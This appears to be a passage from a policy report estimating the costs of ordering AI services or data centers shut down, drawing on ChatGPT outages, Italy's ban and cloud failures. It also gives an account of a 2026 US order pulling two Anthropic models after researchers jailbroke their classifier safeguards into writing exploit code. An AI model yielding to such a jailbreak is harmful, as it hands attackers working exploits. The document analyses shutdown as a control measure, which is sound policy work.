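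Estimates of electricity use give a rough idea of how much computing is for AI. In December 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers had used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023. Servers with specialized AI chips used a little over 40 terawatt-hours, roughly 23% of the total, not counting cooling. That share has probably risen since, because companies have been buying AI chips much faster than ordinary servers. The 23% includes both training and inference, so inference alone would account for less.

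The amount of other computing an order would stop depends on where the AI chips are, so AI's share of national data center power isn't enough to estimate it. Suppose a country has 100 equally large data centers and AI uses a quarter of their total power. If all the AI is in 25 dedicated buildings, officials can close those without stopping any other computing. If AI uses a quarter of the power in every building, officials would have to close all 100 to stop all the AI, and would also stop other computing that uses three times as much power.

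Electricity use is also a poor guide to the harm from a shutdown. Approving a card payment takes far less computing than generating a long report, but a shopper whose card fails may be unable to buy food or medicine. A data center that uses 90% of its power for AI could still run the only working copy of a payment system on the other 10%. Operators can protect such a system by keeping a second copy in another region, as long as the order doesn't close that region too.

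### How quickly people would be harmed

How serious an interruption is depends on how long the service can be down before someone gets hurt. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems, where one part quickly affects the next and people have little spare time or capacity to correct an error. The same idea helps to compare services during a shutdown. A service has slack if its work can wait or if trained people can do it another way. The times below are rough judgments, not measurements.

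| Service | When harm is likely to begin | Manual procedure | Which order would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant in a government office | Days or weeks | Staff write the document themselves | Any order covering its AI model |
| Hospital note-taking tool | Hours, as appointments run late | Clinicians type or dictate their notes | Any order covering its AI model |
| Emergency dispatch system | Seconds or minutes | Dispatchers use radio, paper and maps, but handle fewer calls | Closure of its data center, if no backup takes over; an AI order only if dispatch relies on AI |

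A drafting assistant is the easiest AI tool to do without, because most letters and reports can wait. Staff can write documents with legal or medical deadlines first.

An AI note-taking tool listens to a consultation and drafts the record, which a clinician then checks. If a shutdown disables the tool, the clinician can still treat the patient. But if the hospital has used the saved time to book more appointments, clinicians must choose between seeing fewer patients and writing notes late at night. A rushed or missing note could also lead the next doctor to give the wrong drug. Hospitals could reduce this risk by canceling routine appointments on the first day of the shutdown, but that would shift some of the harm to people waiting for care.

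A dispatch system matches emergency calls with the nearest available ambulance or fire engine. Conventional systems don't use a language model, so an order against AI services might not affect them. Closing their data center, however, could delay an ambulance almost immediately. Dispatchers can fall back on radio and paper, but that works only if they have practiced it and enough of them are on duty. A large closure would make this harder, because other failures could increase the number of emergency calls just as each call took longer to handle.

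### Untested fallbacks

None of the inventories or surveys above records whether a service has a tested fallback. The closest is the OMB form, on which agencies report whether a deployed high-impact use has "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm." But a fail-safe might only switch off a tool that is giving dangerous answers, without settling who does the work afterward. Brookings also found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required details about managing risk.

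An official considering a shutdown would need to know how long each service can run without AI, how many people can still do the work by hand and when they last tried it. The OMB form has no field for any of these. It records the supplier's name but not the data center where the model runs, so officials could not use it to tell which services would stop if they closed a particular data center. Contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed uses for which Brookings found such information, so an agency might depend on an outside company to put a replacement in place.

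Organizations may not know everywhere they use AI. After the Pentagon's order, government contracts lawyer Franklin Turner said most suppliers would find it very hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*. One difficulty is that a contractor's software may contain other companies' components, which may include code from Anthropic.

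A fallback that works when one supplier fails may be useless in a broad shutdown. The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from several companies, including OpenAI and xAI, so it should now cope better with losing any one of them. An order to shut down all cloud-hosted AI would stop all of those models at once, and analysts would have to go back to sorting intelligence without them. No public record shows whether they have practiced this.

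## What happened when AI services and data centers stopped

No country has lost all its AI services at once, but smaller interruptions are common. Italy went without ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, AI developers' systems often fail for a few hours, and faults at large technology suppliers have grounded flights and disabled banking apps. Short losses of AI have so far done little damage that economists could measure, but failures of general computing have cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

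### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that OpenAI had broken privacy law, and the company blocked Italian internet addresses from ChatGPT until April 28. The ban was unexpected and unrelated to how Italian firms were performing, so economists can compare Italy with similar countries over the same weeks and attribute most of the difference to the loss of ChatGPT.

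The most dramatic result comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), a paper that Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced. They followed more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing a finished version of software fell by about half in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. Releases are rare, so this was a drop from 2.4% of these users on an ordinary day to about 1.2%. Their total activity on the site didn't change significantly, and the ban had no clear effect on users who listed no organization.

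The replacement paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), has a larger sample and a much weaker result. It added Spain to the comparison, for a total of more than 36,000 users, and compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. It found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' output, though they closed fewer issues (bug reports or requests for changes). Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT's mistakes had been wasting beginners' time. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong. This explanation probably doesn't apply much to the models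 of 2026.

Four days may also be too short to see the damage. A programmer who has already designed a feature can finish it without help and run into trouble only when starting the next one. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) therefore studied the whole ban in *Beyond Code*, along with the eight weeks before it and the four weeks after. From data on 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal, they estimate that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed changes. Programmers' use of languages new to them fell by 8.4%. Contrary to Kreitmeir and Raschky, they found that ChatGPT increased beginners' productivity the most. The two papers conflict less over the first few days than they seem to, because a small average loss over four weeks is compatible with almost none in the first week.

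Many Italians quickly looked for ways around the ban, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day, the share of Italian Google searches concerning VPNs was 52 percentage points above its expected level on Google's scale, according to Kreitmeir and Raschky, and the increase faded over the next three days. Use of the hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, was about 9% higher throughout the week. These figures suggest that people who wanted to get back into ChatGPT needed days at most, though they don't show how many did. Employees had less freedom to use such tools, since many companies prohibit them on their networks.

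A VPN helped because OpenAI's machines were still running and only access from Italy was blocked. If officials stopped the machines, users would have to find a model running in a country that had not joined the shutdown.

### What investors thought the ban would cost

Share prices seem to show a much greater loss. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 firms of similar size and profitability in the same industries elsewhere in Europe. They then compared industries where ChatGPT could do many of the tasks, such as information and professional services, with industries where it could do few. Over the four weeks, shares of Italian firms in the first group of industries did about 9% worse than those of other Italian firms, after adjusting for the same difference among the matched firms. Shares of small and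 young firms also did about 7% worse than those of large and old ones.

Lost work cannot explain a drop of that size. If a firm's shares were worth 20 times its annual profit, losing all its profit for four weeks would have reduced its value by about 0.4%. Either investors expected something longer or worse, such as permanent restrictions on AI in Italy, or other news about these industries moved their share prices. Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits a lasting fear of regulation better than a temporary loss of output. They also found no significant change in the total value of the Italian stock market.

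Their evidence on financial analysts comes closer to measuring lost work. Analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban than analysts in other countries who covered the same Italian firms. The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), used software that detects AI-written text to show that the Italian analysts' use of AI had fallen. Forecasts became less accurate, and the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell shares widened. So the ban affected some professionals despite the VPNs, though a missing forecast is hard to value in money.

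All these results are now dated. Italians had been able to use ChatGPT for only four months when the ban began, too little time for most firms to reorganize their staff around it. Other AI tools kept working, including GitHub Copilot, which then completed lines of code as a programmer typed. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million weekly users in November 2023, according to an OpenAI figure cited by Kreitmeir and Raschky, and has more than a billion now. Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete tools like the early Copilot raised the number of saved code changes by 40%, and that the increase was 180% once programmers also used agents. One such agent, Claude Code, didn't exist in 2023. By February 2026 it was writing about 4% of the changes saved on GitHub, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. A four-week ban today would probably reduce programmers' output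 by more than 6.4%, but the size of the reduction can't be calculated from the earlier figure.

### When chatbots and coding tools fail

ChatGPT outages provide more recent natural experiments, because they start without warning and researchers can compare the hours of an outage with the same hours on other days.

Much of this research concerns stock trading, because exchanges record every trade. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, examined eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. According to SMU, Cheng and Lin's university in Singapore, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6% below average during them. He (2026), in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, found a similar drop of 5.6% in trading by individual investors. Prices also took longer to reflect new information, according to *Large Language Models, Price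 Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*. These studies show that enough people use ChatGPT while trading for outages to affect the market. But a 6% drop in trading doesn't mean a 6% economic loss, because investors who delay buying a share may be no worse off, and those who never buy it may be better off.

The most detailed study of outages separates their effects on writing software from their effects on running it. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of outages and compared it with records from Ethereum, a public blockchain on which automated programs trade digital currencies. The records show when someone releases a new trading program and every trade that existing programs make. If an AI outage delays new programs while existing ones keep trading, people are using AI to write the programs but not to run them.

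On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of traders releasing a new program fell to 67% of its usual level. It was 82% the next day, 66% on the third day and 123% on the fourth. Over the four days, traders released about 15% fewer programs than usual, though the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to 31%. Existing programs traded at 99% of their normal rate throughout. Wu points out that they have to react in thousandths of a second, while a cloud-hosted language model takes several seconds to reply.

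The daily figures roughly measure how much postponed work people catch up on. Releases were 33%, 18% and 34% below a normal day's number on the first three days, then 23% above it on the fourth. The catch-up covered about a quarter of the shortfall within three days, and it may have continued afterward. The changes on the second and fourth days were small enough to be chance.

This study has several limitations. Its strongest hourly results are for outages at OpenAI. On a second blockchain, Base, the hourly release of trading programs didn't fall when Wu counted outages at all AI developers together, although other measures there did fall. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral were also much rarer during outages, for reasons Wu could not determine. People who write trading programs are unusually skilled and may have little in common with a hospital's billing staff.

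Wu also mentions a contrary earlier finding by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. Customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned better ways of answering from it. A firm would lose less in a shutdown if its staff had learned from using AI, but it would not have this protection if it had replaced them with AI.

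Users often deal with short outages. Wu counted 709 disruptions at 17 AI developers between January 2025 and October 2026 that affected programmers and lasted between one hour and a day. They lasted under four hours on average. At any given time during the main study period, the chance that at least one of the developers was having such a disruption was about one in seven. These disruptions give customers a good reason to keep a second supplier.

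### When general computing fails

The largest recent failure began with a faulty software update, not in a data center. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent the update to customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already installed it crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed procedures, and some banks and broadcasters lost service. By CrowdStrike's count, 99% of the affected computers were back online after about ten days.

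Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services and insures against their failure, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that. The estimate came from a model, not from the companies' accounts. Delta Air Lines, which canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, put its own loss at roughly $500 million.

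The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, more closely resembled a data-center closure. On the night of October 19–20, 2025, a fault in AWS's automated systems erased the internet address of a database service in northern Virginia. Engineers restored the address in less than three hours, but many other AWS services depended on the database, and full recovery took about 15 hours. The outage affected Snapchat, the payment app Venmo, several British banks and many other services around the world.

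Parametrix estimated that the AWS outage directly cost US companies $500 million to $650 million. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses at $38 million to $581 million. The top of that range is about 15 times the bottom, even though the outage's start and end times were known. Customers' losses are uncertain because AWS cannot see them and many customers never calculate them.

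South Korea's experience was worse because the damage was physical. On September 26, 2025, batteries caught fire at a government data center in Daejeon. The fire burned for about 22 hours and destroyed 96 government computer systems. Staff switched off another 551 to protect them. People lost access to mobile identity cards, post office banking and many online government services. The government later raised its count of affected systems to 709, and only about three in ten were working again after two weeks. Most of those still offline were ones the fire had not destroyed. Civil servants also permanently lost files from a shared storage system that had no outside backup. The government measured its recovery by the number of systems restored, which gives no estimate of the economic loss.

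On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, drones struck two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a site in Bahrain, according to Amazon. The company told customers to move their work to other regions and expected a long recovery. Cloud companies spread each region over several sites so that one can fail without stopping the service. This protects against ordinary accidents, but much less against an attack or government order that stops several sites at once.

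No cloud company has gone down completely for days, so estimates of that loss have to come from models. *Cloud Down*, a 2018 report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the risk-modelling firm AIR Worldwide, used data on millions of US businesses to estimate how much income they would lose if one of the three largest cloud companies failed. An outage of three to six days would cost them between $6.9 billion and $14.7 billion, or about $2.4 billion a day. Insurers would pay about a fifth of the total, between $1.5 billion and $2.8 billion.

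### Why these losses cannot simply be multiplied

An estimate of the cost of a national shutdown could be far too high or far too low if it is made by dividing the loss from an AWS outage by 15 hours and multiplying by the number of hours and cloud companies.

Substitutes were still running in each of these failures, so adding up their costs would underestimate the cost of a broad shutdown. For example, a clinic that can use either of two AI suppliers loses almost nothing when only one fails, but it would lose a great deal and might close if both failed together. The June 2026 order against Anthropic covered two models, so it has the same limitation as evidence.

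Substitutes can also make the national loss smaller than the affected company's loss. When Delta cancels a flight and the passenger flies with United, Delta loses a fare and United gains one. The country loses only the passenger's time and the cost of rearranging the trip. If no airline can fly, no other airline's gain offsets Delta's loss, and the passenger doesn't travel.

The daily cost of a stoppage probably also changes as it goes on. A 15-hour outage is too short to show what happens on the fourth day, when medicines may be running short and firms may be missing payrolls. Lloyd's and AIR assumed a nearly constant loss per day, which is convenient for insurers but hasn't been tested.

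Insured losses are the hardest to use. A typical policy starts to pay only after a waiting period, often 8 to 12 hours, and stops at a fixed limit. Many small firms have no such policy. Insured losses were about one-fifth of total losses in the Lloyd's model and between one-tenth and one-fifth in Parametrix's estimate for the CrowdStrike outage. The share could be much lower for a short outage because most policies would pay nothing.

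Some services stay down after the original fault ends. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but customers needed days to recover. AWS had its database back in less than three hours but was still restoring other services 12 hours later. An orderly shutdown should be easier to reverse than a fire, because staff have time to save data and turn machines off in the right order. The systems that staff in Daejeon switched off by hand suggest that restarting might still be slow if the systems that were shut down depend on others that are not yet running.

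### A low and a high daily cost

The estimates below cover the first few days of a US shutdown order that takes effect on a working day. They are calculated from stated assumptions, so a reader who disagrees with one can replace it.

| Order | Starting figure | Assumptions | Cost per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop AI inference only, low | $1.17 billion, the wages for hours that AI saves | People later make up 70% of the work at no extra cost | $0.35 billion |
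| Stop AI inference only, high | $1.42 billion, the same hours at full pay with benefits | Stalled work triples the loss; private users lose $0.25 billion more | $4.5 billion |
| Close general-purpose data centers, low | $2.4 billion, the Lloyd's figure for one large cloud company | Three companies of that size close; losses have grown 1.5 times since 2018 | $11 billion |
| Close general-purpose data centers, high | $128 billion, total US output | Half the day's output is lost and never made up | $64 billion |

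Both estimates for a shutdown of AI inference alone start from the 2.17% of working hours that generative AI saves, spread over 250 working days a year, rather than from AI developers' daily revenue, which is smaller.

The low estimate assumes that AI users went back to their old way of working and caught up with 70% of the backlog. That is optimistic, which is appropriate for a low estimate, since Wu's traders had caught up with only about a quarter of theirs after three days. The customer-support agents who kept their pace are the best evidence that 70% could be right. The low estimate assigns no value to private use, because half of users told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that they would give up AI for a month for around $11 or less.

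The high estimate assumes that firms have reorganized around AI. The tripling comes from the earlier example of two software firms, in which the one that had laid off programmers lost about three times as large a share of its output as the one that had kept them. That ratio is almost certainly too pessimistic for the whole economy in 2026, since most firms have not made such layoffs. The extra $0.25 billion is the estimated daily value of AI to US consumers, halved as a rough way to avoid counting their working hours twice.

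The true cost could exceed the high estimate because the survey behind the 2.17% figure may miss much of the work that AI agents do. If this unrecorded work equaled the amount the survey records, the high estimate would be about $8.8 billion.

**General-purpose data centers.** The low estimate assumes that the three largest cloud companies close and that their customers' losses add up. The factor of 1.5 adjusts for the growth of the US economy in current dollars since 2018. Business use of the cloud has grown much more than that, and the estimate also excludes smaller cloud companies and firms' own data centers. It could still be too high if officials let the most important systems keep running.

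The high estimate is much less certain, since it isn't based on any observed failure. It assumes that a shutdown would stop half the output of an average working day, calculated by dividing annual US output of roughly $32 trillion by 250 working days. A bakery can still bake without a data center, but it may be unable to take cards, its supplier may be unable to process the flour order, and its bank may be unable to pay the staff. For comparison, US output in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy, was about a tenth lower than at the end of 2019. Data centers were still running then, which let tens of millions of people work from home. Both a loss of half of output and the order that caused it would be far outside modern US experience.

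Both ranges are wide, but even the low estimate for closing data centers is more than twice the high estimate for stopping AI alone, and it would still be higher if agents doubled the work at stake. An order that stops AI chips but leaves the rest of the data center running would therefore avoid most of the cost, if officials can identify the chips and switch them off separately.

These figures exclude the cost of deaths and injuries, as well as losses after the order ends. Suppose officials close data centers for one day and services then return at a steady rate over the next five. On average, half the services would be missing during those five days, which adds the equivalent of 2.5 days of full closure. A one-day order would then cost 3.5 times the daily figure, or between about $38 billion and $224 billion. AI services in undamaged data centers should restart sooner, so stopping inference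 alone would probably cost closer to the daily figure multiplied by the number of days.

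## The June 2026 US order that took two Anthropic models offline

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, and most users went without them for 18 days. The US officials acted because they feared what people could do with the models, whereas Italy's regulator had acted over privacy in 2023. The US case is therefore a rare test of whether the cost of a shutdown deters officials who think an AI system is dangerous.

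### From launch to withdrawal in three days

Anthropic released the two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on June 9. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered it only through a program called Project Glasswing, to selected organizations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was the public version. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking.

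Getting around such safeguards is called jailbreaking. On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way to jailbreak the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, asking Anthropic to withdraw the model before ordering it to do so. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users lost access at about 10 p.m. A senior White House official later told Politico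 that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours," according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

On June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reported. The department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

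### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

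Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said the Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and that in one case the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and two from OpenAI, and found that all eight could do it.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but there is some outside support for it. The company showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, and she told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked questions that people defending a system would normally ask.

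Even if Anthropic is right about what the jailbreak produced, officials may have worried more about what a better one would produce. An administration official told Axios that the government did not consider other models national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. Anthropic says that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Its defense was that nobody had yet found one that unlocked the dangerous abilities, but this is reassuring only if one expects Anthropic to find such a jailbreak before anyone else does.

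Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and sends them to an older model, Opus 4.8.

### Export law as an off switch

The Commerce Department used a procedure meant for goods and technical information. Under US export regulations, the department can send a company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public consultation. Rozenshtein writes that the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and he finds the legal basis plausible but uncertain.

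It is unclear whether someone who uses a model has received an export. Handing over the weights would probably count, but a user who sends a prompt gets only an answer, and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department also cited a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet applied the order to all foreigners. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

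These doubts did not slow officials down. Kessler told the committee that such letters don't require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. Officials also stretched their existing authority rather than wait for a law written for the purpose. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act only after the Hugging Face break-in, which came a month after the order.

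### Who lost access and what they lost

Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people." That figure counts everyone who could have used Fable 5, whether or not they had started to in the three days it was available. The people who lost access included Anthropic's own staff and the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). All of Anthropic's other models kept running. The Next Web reported separately that developers who had been trying Fable 5 went back to earlier Opus models or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

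Some customers may have depended on Fable 5 without choosing it. A law firm's guide in the National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned companies whose software automatically adopts the latest model. Such a company's customer service could have switched to Fable 5 on June 9 and stopped working on June 12.

The best public usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many developers' models. It measures traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, calculated that Anthropic's share of this traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of the launch to 17.6% two weeks later, and that its volume fell about 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens to 5.63 trillion.

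Even that small drop probably overstates the loss. Anthropic's volume during the suspension was still roughly a fifth higher than in the week before Fable 5 launched, when it was about 4.6 trillion tokens. The Chinese company Z.ai released a much cheaper coding model, GLM-5.2, on June 16, and would have taken some customers from Anthropic anyway. OpenRouter's figures also leave out customers who buy directly from Anthropic, who might have been less ready to switch.

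The Financial Times article *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue growth "took a hit in June," mostly because of the order, and then recovered. It gives no figure for the loss, but its other numbers allow a rough upper estimate. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May, or about $129 million a day. In August, Fable 5 accounted for about 11% of US companies' spending on Anthropic's tools, according to the payments firm Ramp. If Fable 5 would have brought in the same share of Anthropic's revenue in June, and no customers had switched to another Claude model, Anthropic would have lost about $14 million a day, or $250 million over 18 days. Many customers surely did switch. Willison notes that the older Opus 4.8 had the largest share of spending in Ramp's July data, at 28%.

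Nobody appears to have measured what customers lost. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) called the shutdown "commercially costly" but gave no figure. The strongest claim came from Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers. It sued the government on June 23, alleging "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm because its Canadian developers could no longer use the models. Companies seeking an injunction have to allege harm that money cannot repair, so this wording is unsurprising. It seems unlikely that a firm's survival could depend on a model that had been public for three days, though Legion's complaint was partly about falling behind competitors.

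The loss to computer security is harder to dismiss. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that Firefox engineers fixed 271 bugs in a single release with the help of Mythos Preview, an earlier model. About 80 security experts asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it took a tool away from defenders while attackers could find similar abilities elsewhere. The Firefox figure shows that such a model can help defenders, but it doesn't measure how many flaws went unfixed in June because Mythos 5 was unavailable.

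### Whether cost held officials back

Officials issued a binding order about a day after Amazon's warning. They almost certainly knew it would affect ordinary users, because Anthropic says they had already demanded that the company take both models down completely. They then left Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks. On its face, this is strong evidence against the claim that officials are reluctant to stop a commercial AI service.

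Officials did hesitate, but the cost to users doesn't explain this well, because a voluntary withdrawal would have cut off the same people as the order did. By Sacks's account, Anthropic could also have fixed the flaw, which would have spared users, but officials were asking for a takedown within hours. It seems more likely that they wanted to avoid a public fight with a leading US company, or the precedent the order would set.

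However, the order cost little for a shutdown, because the models were new and their predecessors still worked. The same administration had allowed months to withdraw Claude from the armed forces, which depended on it. This difference is consistent with cost mattering to officials, although the Pentagon's dispute was about contract terms, which gave them less reason to hurry.

Pressure to end the suspension also came quickly. The security experts wrote within days, the office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a congressional letter on June 18, and Legion sued the following week. Sacks wrote that the administration wanted Fable 5 back in general release "as soon as possible," according to InfoQ (2026). Rozenshtein thought the government also had reason to settle, since a long ban could weaken confidence in the US AI industry.

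Cost may therefore have affected how long the shutdown lasted more than whether officials ordered it. The timing doesn't prove this, because Anthropic was meeting the government's demands during the same weeks, and the controls might have ended on June 30 even if nobody had complained. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter ending the controls cited the company's pledge to address security risks and to work with the government on future releases.

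The order also came during a feud between the administration and Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it. Officials might hesitate more before damaging a company they liked. That month they did persuade OpenAI, which had no such feud with them, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). But delaying a new model takes nothing away from people who already use one.

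If officials can expect blame for a costly shutdown, it could have come at the July hearing. Members of both parties criticized Kessler's bureau, but mainly for acting through private letters instead of published rules. Kessler did not sound chastened, and told them that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

### How far the case is from a rogue model

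The government feared that people would misuse Fable 5, not that the model was acting on its own. Anthropic controlled every machine involved and could stop the model in an evening. Officials had no escaped copies to find and no reason to shut down anyone else's computers. They also had an obvious condition for ending the suspension, a better classifier. With a suspected rogue model, investigators might not know what would make it safe to turn the machines back on.

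A broad shutdown would also stop Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the other models that users turned to in June. The low estimate of the cost of stopping all AI inference in the United States is $350 million per working day, about 25 times the $14 million ceiling on Anthropic's lost daily revenue. The first figure measures lost work rather than lost sales, but the gap is large enough to make the June decision a poor guide to what officials would do if a shutdown cost that much.

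### A narrow order with a broad effect

Americans lost access to both models, although the order did not prohibit them from using either, because it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter also threatened criminal penalties. Failing to block even one foreign user could therefore have put the company in legal danger, a greater risk than the business it would lose by blocking Americans. Almost any company would have cut off everybody under those conditions.

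An annex to the June 26 letter listed the organizations that could use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The letter also exempted those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Anthropic therefore no longer had to work out the nationality of each user at an approved organization. It only had to identify the organization, which it could do from its customer records.

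The same difficulty could arise if officials ordered a much larger shutdown and tried to spare hospitals. An AI developer may know which hospitals buy from it directly, but not which ones use its models through another company's medical software. If it had to comply within hours and faced prosecution for leaving the wrong customer connected, it would probably cut off that software company and all the hospitals it serves. To estimate the cost of such an order, officials would need to know which customers each developer can separate from the rest and how long that would take.

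## How officials have handled other costly shutdowns, and what crisis exercises show

The US order of June 2026 is a single case, and the shutdown it caused cost little. Officials have stopped far more valuable activity in other emergencies, often before they could be sure how great the danger was. In the five decisions below, the time from first warning to order ranged from 77 minutes to 135 days. No government has had to decide what to shut down while a rogue AI spread through the world's networks, so the closest evidence comes from exercises in which people play officials.

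### Five costly stoppages

Government staff got their first hint of the September 11 attacks at about 8:25 a.m., when a hijacker accidentally broadcast over an air traffic control frequency, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sept. 11, Minute by Minute*. At 9:42, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) command center in Virginia learned from television that a plane had hit the Pentagon. The center's operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft in the country's airspace to land at the nearest airport, and about 4,500 soon landed safely.

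Nobody had given such an order before. Under the hijacking procedure described in the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17*, reports went up through FAA headquarters to the Pentagon, which would seek approval for a military escort. It was Sliney's first day on the job. USA Today later reported that when he accepted the post, he asked about the limits of his authority and his superior told him there were none.

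Commercial flights began to return two days later, under new security rules. The airlines claimed losses of $1.4 billion, based on four days of operating costs at $340 million a day. The Joint Economic Committee Democratic Staff's *Assessing Losses for the Airline Industry and Its Workers* (2001) objected that grounded planes burn no fuel, that airlines don't have to pay all their staff for canceled flights, and that many of those flights would have lost money anyway. It put the loss at $0.82 billion to $1.1 billion. Aviation Strategy, a trade journal, initially estimated $1 billion. Within two weeks, Congress had granted the airlines $5 billion in cash, which also covered the later drop in traffic, so taxpayers took over much of the cost. The package included nothing for laid-off workers, although airlines had announced almost 100,000 layoffs.

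The Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull started throwing ash high into the air early on April 14, 2010. Britain closed its airspace at noon the next day, and much of northern Europe did the same. Air traffic authorities already had the power to close airspace, and they followed international guidance to keep aircraft out of ash at any concentration. They had good reason for caution, because a British Airways jumbo jet had lost power in all four engines after flying through ash over Indonesia in 1982.

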